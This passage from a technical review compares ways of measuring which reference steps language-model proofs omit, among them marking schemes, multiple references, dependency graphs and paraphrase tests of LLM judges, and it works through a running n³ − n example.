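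To test the grader, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six competitions with 435 solutions by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts scored the solutions using marking schemes, but were told not to treat them as rigid checklists. The final version of ProofGrader runs o3 five times and takes the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average, and 77.7% were within one point of the experts' scores. When two experts graded the same solution, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

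Most of this accuracy came from the marking scheme. In a single run, o3's average error was 1.680 points when it was given only the problem and the candidate, 1.330 when it also had the reference solution, 1.069 when it had the scheme instead, and 0.964 when it had both.

ProofGrader is also useful for choosing among proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs and ProofGrader picked the one it scored highest. Human experts gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. The result mainly shows the value of a finer scale, since the experiment did not vary how the grader treated alternative routes.

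A test of different instructions bears more directly on alternative routes. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the marking scheme strictly, its error rose from 0.964 to 1.095, and it scored proofs about 0.3 points too low on average. With the flexible instructions, it had almost no bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored proofs too high with the flexible instructions, and the strict ones roughly halved that bias and reduced their error by about 0.1 points. A judge has to follow an unfamiliar argument closely to see that one of its steps serves the same purpose as a checkpoint, and the weaker judges apparently gave credit too easily.

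Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *QED-Nano*, which describes a small model trained to write olympiad proofs. They adopted ProofGrader's style of marking scheme and tested two versions of its prompt. The lenient version keeps the rule against deductions for unnecessary checkpoints. The strict version still tells the judge to match a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints, but also to "auto-penalize" omitted rubric steps. These instructions conflict when a valid method has no equivalent for some checkpoint.

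The strict version still agreed better with human graders, with an average error of 1.21 points on 438 solutions to 22 problems, against 1.43 for the lenient version. Harsher grading overall does not explain the difference, because Qu and colleagues subtracted each problem's average score before comparing grades. They appear to have trained QED-Nano with the strict version, since they used only that version in later tests of the grader. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that can grade quickly enough for training. The result therefore fits what Ma and colleagues found with weaker judges, but it does not show that strict matching is better for a strong one.

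Even a flexible judge depends on the scheme it receives. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new schemes with the same prompt, o3's error rose from 0.964 to 1.156. Some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts must come from their using the same schemes. The experts who reviewed the schemes also complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one problem, the generated scheme gave points for steps of that solution, while the contest's own scheme gave points for the strength of the bound proved, whatever the method.

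### Scoring against several references

Another way to allow for alternative routes is to collect more references. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) takes reference solutions from an online problem-solving forum and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade candidates in five stages. The model groups similar references, finds the group closest to the candidate, splits a reference from that group into main steps and substeps, distributes seven points among them, and grades the candidate. The steps used for grading therefore depend on the candidate's own method.

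They tested several versions on two sets of solutions with human grades. One set came from MathArena, a site that publishes graded model solutions to recent competitions. The other was 90 solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist. The table gives the average error in points on the 0–7 scale.

| Grading method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
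| Closest reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference, steps and rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric gives more points to ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Rubric gives points for intermediate results reached | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Both kinds of rubric combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Adding the closest reference helped little on MathArena. A grader that gave every solution the average score would have had an error of 1.87 there, lower than that of either method without a rubric. The large improvement came when the model also split the reference into steps and assigned points to them. Extra computation does not seem to explain this improvement, because averaging repeated grades from the same method brought no consistent gain.

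These results support using reference steps, but they leave open how much the matching contributed, because Mahdavi and colleagues did not test the full procedure with a randomly chosen reference. They attribute the weakness of the combined rubric to a mismatch between its two kinds of credit. In their explanation, how hard an idea is to find depends on the route a particular reference takes, whereas an intermediate result may be common to several routes.

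A judge could do something similar for the omission rate by comparing the candidate with each reference and keeping the lowest result, much as *MME-CoT* keeps the recall for the best-fitting method. In the example of n³ − n, suppose that the grader adds a second reference with four steps:

1. The remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n.
2. Calculate n³ − n for one integer with each of the six possible remainders.
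3. All six values are multiples of 6.
4. Therefore 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n.

| Candidate | Factorisation reference | Remainder reference | Lowest rate | Valid proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full proof, reworded | 0% | 75% | 0% | Yes |
| B: one-sentence proof | 50% | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| C: all six remainders | 83% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| D: computer check to 10,000 | 83% | 25% | 25% | No |

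Candidate C drops from 83% to 0%, as it should. But candidate D drops to 25%, because it omits only the step showing that six cases are enough. The invalid D now scores better than the valid B. Extra references correct the penalty for taking another route but not the penalty for terseness, and they can improve the score of an invalid solution that resembles one of them.

Adding a reference can only lower this rate or leave it unchanged, so problems with many references will tend to look easier than problems with few. Taking the minimum also favours comparisons in which the judge credited steps by mistake. RefGrader avoids this second problem by choosing the reference before it grades. Neither method handles a proof that starts with one approach and finishes with another, since it may match only half of each reference. If about a quarter of models' correct solutions use techniques missing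 from a whole collection of human solutions, as in the study by Petrov and colleagues, many valid proofs would still have no suitable reference.

### How much a proof may leave out

A grader who accepts other routes must still decide how much detail a proof needs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,062 proofs written by language models for 1,010 problems, has unusually explicit rules on this. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection for it, labeled each proof correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them.

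The judges usually saw an official solution, but under their guide, INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, every valid method counted as correct. A proof passed if it would earn at least five points out of seven. It lost about one point for skipping a step that follows with little reasoning or work, so it could still pass. But a proof failed if it omitted heavy algebra, even if it explained how to do the calculation. It also failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, or if it extended a pattern without proving that it continues.

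The models had been told not to skip steps, and INSAIT instructed judges to assume that a model that skipped a step could not derive it. Mathematicians usually give a trusted colleague the benefit of the doubt, because the colleague could supply the details if asked. A language model may write "clearly" whether or not it has an argument, so the stricter assumption is reasonable when the written proof is the only evidence.

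These rules distinguish between omissions that the omission rate counts equally. A missing page of algebra and a missing remark that one of two consecutive integers is even could each count as one missing step, but only the missing algebra would cause a proof in the corpus to fail.

The rules also show that a grader can accept every route and still be demanding. For one part of the corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions with a correct final answer and had judges check the arguments. Of o3's solutions in that part, only 59.5% contained a valid proof. So we can't presume that a solution with a correct answer and many missing steps is sound just because alternative routes exist.

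Marking schemes also have to specify which steps a solver may omit on each problem, and the choices are sometimes odd. One of the schemes for QED-Nano concerns a sequence that starts at 1, where each later term is a fixed whole number plus the number of divisors of the previous term. The solver must prove that the sequence eventually repeats in a cycle. A solver loses no points for stating without proof that a number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors. But a solver who proves that the terms stay below some limit can get at most five points unless they also say explicitly that there are only finitely many possible values, so one must recur. Many mathematicians would consider both omissions harmless.

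Petrov and colleagues think how brief a proof should be depends on the reader, since an expert may want a compressed argument and a student a fuller one. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has a strong model shorten each proof as far as it can while keeping the argument equivalent, then divides the original word count by the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. This score doesn't measure omitted steps, because a wordy proof can still be incomplete.

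ProofRank compares two proofs only if both have the right answer and pass a completeness check, which requires each step to follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The check matters because a failed proof can look concise. When the researchers removed it and included wrong answers, Step-3.5-Flash, which solved only 34.3% of the problems, gained 303 points for conciseness on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, lost 375 points.

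Models can be both concise and correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had the two highest ratings for conciseness and were among the three most accurate models. But asking models to be brief lowered the share of problems they solved correctly and completely. The median drop across models was 5.5 percentage points for a mild request and 10.9 for a strong one, and the worst-affected model lost 31.7 points. Petrov and colleagues report that models told to be brief often skipped difficult steps or asserted them without proof.

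Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors by GPT-OSS-120B, which judged whether solutions were complete. Its verdicts were right for 93.5% of 200 randomly chosen solutions, but it may reject a valid terse proof if it cannot fill in an easy step, and requests for brevity would produce more such proofs. Even so, the result weakens the argument that omissions only reflect style, because a model under pressure to write less does not reliably leave out the right things.

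### The argument for a fixed list

A defender of the omission rate can accept that valid proofs take many routes and still object that a proof's validity is not known before grading. A judge allowed to match any step to any checkpoint with "the same logical role" may accept a bad argument. Ma and colleagues found cases of this when they read 50 solutions on which ProofGrader had disagreed sharply with the experts. One proof by DeepSeek-R1 relied on the false claim that a certain quantity is never negative. The whole method fails without that claim, but ProofGrader treated the error as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

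ProofGrader was also sometimes too strict. When o3 mislabelled one point in an otherwise sound coordinate proof, ProofGrader treated everything that depended on that point as unproved. Across the benchmark, it scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Its discretion therefore made its scores less predictable, but not lenient overall.

The better argument for a fixed list is that other people can check the result. Two readers who disagree about whether a proof deserves four points or five may have trouble working out why, but if they disagree about whether step 4 appears in the text, they can look for it. They can also inspect the list before grading begins and remove steps that a good proof might not need. RefGrader's lists allow this, since the model can prepare them before it receives a candidate. The procedure used by Bayat and colleagues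 does not, because their judge splits the gold solution again for each candidate.

References also help judges that could not solve the problem themselves. Without a reference or marking scheme, o3 overscored poor proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. For one Putnam competition problem, it gave full marks to a proof that relied on a false inequality. With the reference and scheme, it found the error and gave the proof one point.

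This benefit is smaller when the judge only has to decide whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues had eight models judge 292 proofs with and without the official solutions, and found no significant improvement when the models had them. GPT-5 was right 89.3% of the time without the solutions and 89.0% with them. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a model without a reference could separate complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, but was poor at judging how far an incomplete proof had got.

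A list of reference steps therefore seems most useful for measuring partial progress. Bayat and colleagues apply theirs to solutions that have already reached the right answer, where it matters more whether the argument is complete. Counting missing reference steps cannot establish that for a proof that takes another route.

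## The view that steps should be scored by what depends on them

Researchers who hold a third view keep the reference solution but object to treating its steps as a flat list. In the proof that 6 divides n³ − n, the omission rate gives the factorisation the same weight as the remark that 2 and 3 are coprime, even though four of the other steps depend on the factorisation and only the conclusion depends on the remark. These researchers record which steps depend on which, and use that record to decide how much an omission matters. They disagree about how to treat a solution that states a late result without the steps that lead to it.

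### The graph for n³ − n

A *dependency graph* shows the gold steps as nodes, with an arrow from each step to every step that relies on it. No step can rely on itself, even indirectly, so the arrows never form a loop. Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. To draw one, an annotator lists for each step only the earlier steps that it directly requires. For the six gold steps:

- Step 1 (the factorisation) and step 5 (2 and 3 are coprime) require no earlier step.
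- Step 2 (the factors are consecutive) requires step 1.
- Step 3 (one factor is even) and step 4 (one is a multiple of 3) each require step 2.
- Step 6 (the conclusion) requires steps 3, 4 and 5.

The graph therefore goes from step 1 to step 2, then splits into two branches that rejoin at step 6, which also has a separate arrow from step 5.

A step's position in the graph does not indicate its difficulty. Three later steps depend on step 2, but anyone who sees (n − 1)n(n + 1) knows that the factors are consecutive. Writers may well omit a step because it is obvious, even if much of the proof depends on it.

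### Crediting the steps behind a stated result

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, drew dependency graphs for physics problems from a book of American PhD qualifying questions. Each node is a formula from the reference solution. When a candidate states one of these formulas, it also gets credit for every formula that leads to it:

score = (matched formulas and all their prerequisites) ÷ (all formulas in the graph)

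This rule is a compromise between requiring a match for every formula, which would penalise a solver who reached a correct result by another derivation, and crediting every earlier step in the list, which would be too generous because some of those steps belong to other branches. In the n³ − n proof, a candidate that states step 4 would get credit for steps 1 and 2 but not for step 3.

A program checks whether two formulas match, so the method needs no judge. The program first puts constants into a standard form, so it treats kQq/r² and Qq/(4πε₀r²) as the same electric force. It then picks one variable, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, solves both equations for the chosen variable and compares the solutions. It rejects the match after one disagreement and confirms it only after at least ten successful trials.

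This matching would not transfer easily to proofs. Most steps in the n³ − n proof are statements in words, and Zhao and colleagues excluded problems with purely textual answers. The factorisation is an equation, but every value of n satisfies it, so its solutions would not distinguish it from any other identity in n.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that their scoring rule is optimal, in the sense that it is the only rule that credits every matched formula, credits the prerequisites of anything credited, and credits nothing else. The proof assumes that a single matched formula is always enough to justify credit for another, and that prerequisites come earlier in the reference solution. The theorem doesn't show that a grader should credit prerequisites, because every rule it considers already does so.

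The evidence from human graders is also limited. Experts scored 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3, and Zhao and colleagues compared these scores with each automatic method's using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the solutions identically and about 0 when they are unrelated. Their method reached 0.346, against 0.294 for a language-model judge and 0.213 for an earlier step-based method. The judge could give only 0 or 1, so it could not reproduce a finer human ranking. With 70 solutions, chance could also explain the 0.05 difference between their method and the judge, and the published significance tests show only that each correlation is above zero.

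The main difficulty for measuring omissions is that a correct final answer earns full marks by design, because the instructions for building the graphs require every formula to lead to a final answer. Bayat and colleagues compute the omission rate only for correct answers, and under this rule the rate for all of those answers would be 0%. The rule is more informative about wrong answers. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting got 29.4% of final answers right and had an average step score of 54.1%. If its correct answers earned full marks as intended, its incorrect solutions averaged about 35%.

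Full marks for the answer are reasonable when the answer is hard to guess. In one problem, the answer is the speed of a leaking bucket when it becomes empty, which is (Pτ/m) ln((M + m)/M) − gτ. A solver who writes that formula has almost certainly derived it. But in another published example, with 24 formulas in its graph, the solver must find a charge density and then the total charge, which is zero. Every other formula leads to "Q = 0", so under the published rule that one line earns credit for all 24.

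The same example contains an error. The problem gives an electric field proportional to e^(−br)/r, but the reference density is the one for a field proportional to e^(−br)/r². At least one arrow in the graph therefore leads to a formula that does not follow from its prerequisites. A solver who found the right density would not match the reference, but would still get credit for the wrong density by adding that the total charge is zero.

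### Withholding credit until the prerequisites appear

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mr.LHDR*, use the opposite rule. Their 102 questions test web research rather than mathematics, and each requires a chain of conclusions drawn from web pages, images and documents, 12.1 on average. One chain starts with a photograph of an iPhone 15 Pro Max, goes from its titanium frame to the SR-71 aircraft, and continues through a flight simulator to a museum. A response gets credit for a conclusion only if it states the conclusion correctly and has also earned credit for everything the conclusion depends on:

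credit for a step = (1 if the response states it, otherwise 0) × (the credits of its direct prerequisites, multiplied together)

The score for a question is the average credit over all its steps. If a conclusion is missing, every step that depends on it gets zero credit, while steps on separate branches keep their credit.

Guo and colleagues report this *dependency-gated* score beside plain coverage of the same conclusions. GPT-5.5 covered 73.6% of the conclusions, or 70.3% with gating. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop of the 25 systems, from 46.7% to 37.8%. These drops are small for such long chains, where missing the first conclusion could remove credit for almost all the others, probably because most failures came late. Responses failed to correctly state 48.8% of the conclusions in the first third of the graphs' levels and 69.3% in the last third. Mathematical writers often skip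 easy steps near the start, so gating could lower their scores far more.

The two rules would also treat correct answers very differently. GPT-5.5 answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, but only 34.3% of its responses had both the right answer and every required conclusion. About a fifth of its correct answers therefore had a required conclusion missing or wrong, and prerequisite crediting would have hidden all of these cases.

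Guo and colleagues say that their scores describe what a response states, not the system's internal reasoning. Gating assumes that an unstated conclusion cannot support anything. This is sensible for web research, because a reader cannot work out which phone is in a photograph from the name of a museum. But the reader of a proof can often supply a missing step, such as the fact that at least one of three consecutive integers is even.

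### Both rules applied to the four candidates

Candidate B, the one-sentence proof, states steps 1, 2 and 6. Under prerequisite crediting, stating step 6 also earns credit for steps 3, 4 and 5, so B is scored as omitting nothing. Under gating, B gets no credit for step 6 because those three steps are absent. It keeps credit only for steps 1 and 2, which gives an omission rate of 67%.

| Candidate | Plain count | Prerequisites credited | Dependency-gated | Any of the three, goal left out | Valid proof? |
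|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full proof, reworded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| B: one-sentence proof | 50% | 0% | 67% | 60% | Yes |
| C: all six remainders | 83% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| D: computer check to 10,000 | 83% | 0% | 100% | 100% | No |

Prerequisite crediting also gives candidate D a perfect score, although D proves nothing. Any solver can copy the conclusion of a "prove that" problem from the problem statement, so including it is no evidence that the solver worked through the earlier steps. The obvious remedy is to leave the conclusion out of the count. B then omits three of the five remaining steps and D omits all five.

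With the goal left out, the graph doesn't change the scores of these four candidates, because none of them states a late step while skipping an earlier one. It would matter if B were changed slightly to read: "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), where one factor is even and one is a multiple of 3, so 6 divides it." This version omits steps 2 and 5. With the goal still left out, its omission rate is 40% by the plain count, 20% with prerequisite crediting and 80% with gating. The gated rate is so high because both divisibility facts depend on the unstated remark that the factors are consecutive. Gating therefore scores this version worse than the original B, even though this version explains more.

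Both rules also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a solution contains every step of a 12-step chain and the judge overlooks each step with a probability of 5%, plain coverage would average 95%, but gated coverage would average only about 73%, because each overlooked step also removes the credit for every step after it. Prerequisite crediting can instead inflate the score, because wrongly marking the last step as present earns credit for the whole chain.

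### Recording more than one route

Candidates C and D tie under every rule in the table because the graph contains only one way to reach the conclusion. Adding the remainder argument to an ordinary graph would not help. The arrows from steps 3, 4 and 5 mean the conclusion needs all three, so an arrow from the remainder argument would look like a fourth requirement.

*From Sorry to QED* (2026) deals with this problem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It represents a proof as a *hypergraph*, in which a single arrow can start from several nodes. For n³ − n, one arrow would run from steps 3, 4 and 5 to the conclusion, and another from the steps of candidate C's remainder argument to the same conclusion.

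A gated rule could then credit the conclusion if all the sources of at least one arrow are present. C would pass. D would fail because it lacks the step that makes six cases enough, but B would also fail because it doesn't state steps 3, 4 and 5. A hypergraph can therefore distinguish a valid alternative route from an unsupported claim if an annotator has recorded that route, but it still can't distinguish a terse proof from an unsupported claim.

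### Keeping only the essential steps

Annotators can remove unimportant steps before grading begins instead of scoring steps by their place in a graph. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, did this for ReasoningMath-Plus, a set of 150 problems. For each problem, people wrote a *skeleton*, a list of intermediate assertions that are necessary for the answer and together sufficient to derive it. The skeletons have 2 to 10 steps, with an average of 4.65. A candidate may word these assertions differently and include additional reasoning.

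The published score is less tolerant than this description suggests. Gemini 3 Pro checks each step of the candidate against the skeleton and marks it valid or invalid. The score starts as the share of valid steps, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then falls by up to five points for the first error, with a larger deduction the earlier the error comes, and by up to three points if the number of steps differs from the reference. The deduction for length is:

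deduction = 4r × eʳ, where r = (difference in number of steps) ÷ (reference number of steps)

The deduction is 1.5 times as large when the candidate is shorter than the reference. A valid three-step solution to a problem with a five-step reference would lose the maximum of three points.

The denominator of the starting score is the number of steps in the candidate, not in the skeleton. A missing assertion therefore lowers the score only by making the solution shorter, so length in effect serves as the test of whether something is missing. A solution could replace the key assertion with a routine one and avoid the deduction. The deduction for early errors is also a crude substitute for a dependency graph, because it depends only on position. A false remark in the first step lowers the score more than a false lemma near the end, even if nothing later uses the remark.

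Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, of which 996 had correct answers. Zheng and colleagues describe 66 of these, or 6.6%, as lucky guesses because they scored 3 or less. Some probably were, but others may have been sound short solutions that the judge misread. A three-step solution measured against five reference steps could score 0 if the judge rejected only its first step.

The scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those of human graders, but the graders worked from the same skeletons. They gave up to seven of ten points for the share of skeleton steps that a solution covered, and three for the answer, then deducted points for repetition, early errors and lack of rigour. The comparison therefore tests how well the automated score reproduces grading by skeleton, but it doesn't test whether a skeleton is a fair standard for a solution that takes another route.

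### Looking for steps that nothing uses

The graph can also come from the candidate solution itself. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, have a model write each step with its justification and the earlier steps it relies on. They call a solution *logically closed* if every step except the final one is used by some later step. Their *perfect reasoning rate* is the share of solutions that are logically closed and have the correct answer. The annotation instructions let annotators list only the smallest set of earlier steps that each step directly requires, so they cannot make a stray remark look useful by linking it to everything that follows.

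Zhang and colleagues collected 2,894 graphs of correct, logically closed solutions to competition problems. People checked 50 of them and approved 49. Five models then wrote 32 solutions to each problem in three 2025 contests, using examples from this collection as a guide. On AIME problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer 52.4% of the time, but its perfect reasoning rate was only 17.0%. When the model could reason at length before answering, the figures rose to 64.0% and 35.9%.

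Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models often find answers by searching rather than by coherent inference. In one example that supports this, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the area of a heptagon formed by reflecting two points of a triangle. It calculated the areas of several smaller triangles, which it could have added and subtracted to get the answer, but then assigned coordinates to the points and used a standard area formula instead. The final answer was correct, but no later step used two of the triangle areas.

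But unused steps do not make a proof invalid. Of the 33 steps in that solution, eight had no later use, and two of these only restated the problem's condition that certain points lie on a line in a given order. Later calculations relied on that order without citing it. A solution can therefore fail the test because it restates the problem or leaves out a citation.

Logical closure also can't detect most omissions. Zhang and colleagues use the term *under-reasoning* for solutions that leave out necessary steps, and expect it to lower the perfect reasoning rate, but their formula checks only whether later steps use the stated ones. Candidate B passes because its factorisation leads to the remark about consecutive integers, which leads to the conclusion. Candidate D also passes because its only evidence, the check of 10,000 cases, leads directly to its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues assume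 that each stated step is correct and leave local errors to process reward models or computer algebra, so a separate check would have to reject D's inference from 10,000 cases to all integers.

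## How wording and step size change the count

On any of these views, someone has to decide how to divide the gold proof into steps, and a judge then has to recognise each step in a candidate solution that words it differently. Both decisions can change the omission rate even when the candidate's mathematics stays the same.

### A test with a known answer

Bayat and colleagues tell their judge, GPT-5, to count a step as present if the same reasoning appears in other words, but they don't report how well it follows that instruction. They tested the reward model's stability by deleting steps from solutions, and they checked by hand how GPT-5 had sorted the problems. They don't describe testing whether paraphrasing a solution changes the omission rate, or having a person check GPT-5's judgments of individual steps.

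A paraphrase test would take little work. A researcher rewords a gold solution without changing its logic and gives it to the judge as though a model had written it. The reworded solution contains every gold step, so its true omission rate is 0%, and any step the judge reports as missing is a false absence. Candidate A in the n³ − n example is a reworded gold solution, and a judge that overlooked one of its six steps would give it an omission rate of 17%. Testing 100 gold solutions of ten steps each would produce 1,000 verdicts, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often the judge makes this mistake.

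*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) studies models that translate written proofs into Lean, but its procedure for rewording proofs can also be used here. A language model either restates the theorem and proof in its own words or reorganises the proof into numbered steps. Two models did both, which gave five versions of each proof, including the original. For the omission rate, comparing the restated and numbered versions would show whether judges overlook steps mainly because they are hard to find in continuous prose.

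A paraphrasing model may drop a step, in which case the judge is right to report it, so a person should read every step the judge marks as missing. The judge should also grade the unaltered gold solution several times to set a baseline, because, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, its verdicts can differ on an identical prompt. Only the errors above that baseline are due to wording. A judge that marked every step as present would pass the test perfectly. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore pairs tests where the verdict should stay the same, such as paraphrasing and reformatting, with tests that reverse the meaning of an answer, where it should change.

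Even with these precautions, the result would probably be too favourable to the judge. Real candidates put steps in a different order, use other notation and include material that the gold solution lacks. Rewordings by a language model may also be easier to recognise than human ones. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) compared two small retrieval models trained to find reworded copies of mathematics problems. One learned from pairs written by a language model, and the other from pairs verified by computer algebra. The first led by 45 percentage points on a benchmark whose rewordings also came from a language model, but by less than 10 on problems that human authors had printed in two languages. A paraphrase test for judges should therefore include some human rewordings.

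### What judge errors do to the rate

Let m be the true omission rate. Let a be the false-absence rate, the share of present steps that the judge marks absent, and b the false-presence rate, the share of absent steps that it marks present. The judge correctly reports a share m(1 − b) of all the gold steps as missing and wrongly adds a share (1 − m)a. So:

observed rate = m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a

With m = 30%, a = 10% and b = 20%, the observed rate is 24% + 7% = 31%. This is within one point of the true 30% only because two errors nearly cancel. The judge misses real omissions worth 6 points and reports false ones worth 7.

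Comparisons between models do not benefit from this cancellation. The formula can also be written as:

observed rate = a + (1 − a − b)m

Any true difference is therefore multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.7 in this example. A model that really omits 10% of the steps would score 17%, and one that omits 50% would score 45%, so a true gap of 40 points would be measured as 28.

Epidemiologists know this relation from estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. Solving for the true rate gives:

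m = (observed rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

In the example, (31% − 10%) ÷ 0.7 recovers the true 30%. To use the correction, researchers must estimate a and b from human-labelled steps. A smaller factor magnifies errors in those estimates more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports factors of 0.40 to 0.67 for two judges that assessed whether answers to mathematics questions were correct. Deciding whether a step is present is a different task, but these figures suggest that 0.7 is not too pessimistic.

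The shrinkage applies only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets of solutions. Suppose base and tool runs both truly omit 47% of the gold steps, but the judge's false-absence rate is 5 points higher for tool runs. The extra false absences among the 53% of steps that are present would then raise the tool runs' measured omission rate by 0.53 × 5, or about 2.6 points, which is the whole average gap in the central study. A false-presence rate 5.5 points lower for tool runs would have the same effect.

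Such a difference is plausible because the judge may not recognise steps that a program carries out, but nobody has shown that it happened. Judge error could equally have hidden part of a real effect. If a and b total 30% in both kinds of run, an observed gap of 2.6 points corresponds to a true gap of 3.7 points.

Fiedler gives a real example of unequal errors. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did almost equally well on a set of mathematics questions, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 percentage points. But Gemma came out 4.6 points behind when one judge graded the answers and 3.8 points behind when the other did. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been fairly confident that Qwen was better. When Fiedler measured a judge's error rates on one model's answers and used them in the standard correction for both models, the deficits grew to 8.9 and 5.7 points.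 A different correction, which used separate human labels for each model, brought the estimates to within about a point of zero.

To apply this lesson to PyMath, people would have to label steps from base and tool runs separately. Distinguishing a false-absence rate of 10% from one of 15% at about two standard errors requires roughly 350 truly present steps from each kind of run. With ten gold steps per solution, about half of them present, each kind of run would need some 65 solutions, and probably more because errors within one solution tend to occur together. A more direct test would be to have a model rewrite tool-run solutions in the style of base-run solutions, without adding any argument, and have the judge grade both versions. If the rewritten solutions had a lower omission rate, the difference would be due to the prose.

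### How much rewording affects judges

In the most relevant measurement, by Hasan and colleagues, olympiad medalists disagreed with 6.7% of the automated step verdicts. This is good accuracy, but it still allows the error described above. For instance, a judge could wrongly mark as absent 4.2% of the steps that are present in base runs and 9.2% of those in tool runs.

The rate at which judges disagree also sets a minimum for their average error rate. *TopoGraphRAG-Bench* (2026), which tests how well systems gather evidence from documents, had three models from different developers decide which reasoning steps a response covers. Pairs of judges agreed 85% to 90% of the time. When two judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so a pair's average error rate is at least half its disagreement rate, or about 5% to 8% here. The error rate could be higher, because both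 judges may make the same mistake.

These totals don't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives a full breakdown for a judge that graded answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected. Many of its mistakes were probably on answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough, which also describes a terse proof. If a step judge had the same two error rates, a true omission rate of 30% would appear as about 40%.

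Judges can be far less reliable when the mathematics itself takes an unfamiliar form. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) had three open models check worked solutions of linear equations. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides. A less familiar one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, which is unnecessary but valid. The judges wrongly rejected 2% to 8% of the correct standard solutions and 76% to 85% of the correct unfamiliar ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven attempts didn't help, because the judges made the same mistake consistently. They still rejected 81% to 88% of the correct unfamiliar solutions.

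Mazdarani and Toxtli changed the algebra rather than the wording. Their judges had no reference solution and assessed validity rather than the presence of a step. The judges were also small models. A judge like GPT-5 would surely do much better on linear equations, although it might have similar trouble with an unusual step in an olympiad proof. Training on explanations from a stronger model cut one judge's wrongful rejections from 76% to 5%, but its acceptance of solutions with a flawed step and a correct answer rose from 28% to 43%. Making a judge more tolerant of unfamiliar steps may therefore also produce more false presences.

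Models can also wrongly treat two different steps as equivalent. *EquivPruner* (2025) used a GPT model to label pairs for MathEquiv, its dataset of equivalent and non-equivalent mathematical steps. The model's two common faults were ignoring the conditions attached to a conclusion and matching steps that reached the same result by different procedures. Examples of both were added to the prompt. The second fault would be serious for the omission rate, because a candidate that states only a result could get credit for deriving it.

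Evidence from reward models is mixed. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that several leading reward models became much less accurate after input changes that should not have affected the ranking of answers. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that rephrasing a solution or changing its verbosity usually moved two process reward models' scores by less than 0.1. Sensitivity to wording evidently varies considerably with the model and the task, so a step judge needs its own test.

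### Matching formulas and numbers

One way to avoid the problem is to match mathematical objects instead of sentences. Zhao and colleagues' physics benchmark compares formulas by solving them with random values. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers. Each of its engineering problems comes from a program that also computes every intermediate quantity, and these are the values a derivation along the reference route should contain. A value counts as present if the response states it to within 0.5%, allowing for a change of units, regardless of the wording around it.

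Three experts labelled each of 300 responses to test this method. Matching by number alone reached an F1 score of 0.926 against their labels (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The score rose to 0.958 when a language model checked whether the values the program had not found were present. But the program ignores what a number refers to and where it occurs, so a value that turns up by coincidence counts as present, and a valid solution that bypasses an intermediate quantity gets no credit for it.

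Most steps in a proof contain no such number. For algebraic steps, *DAG-Math* proposes a normal form that removes differences in synonyms, variable names and the order of terms in a sum. It does not expand or factor expressions, since those count as reasoning steps. If the program also treated n³ − n and (n − 1)n(n + 1) as the same expression, the first step of the n³ − n proof would disappear.

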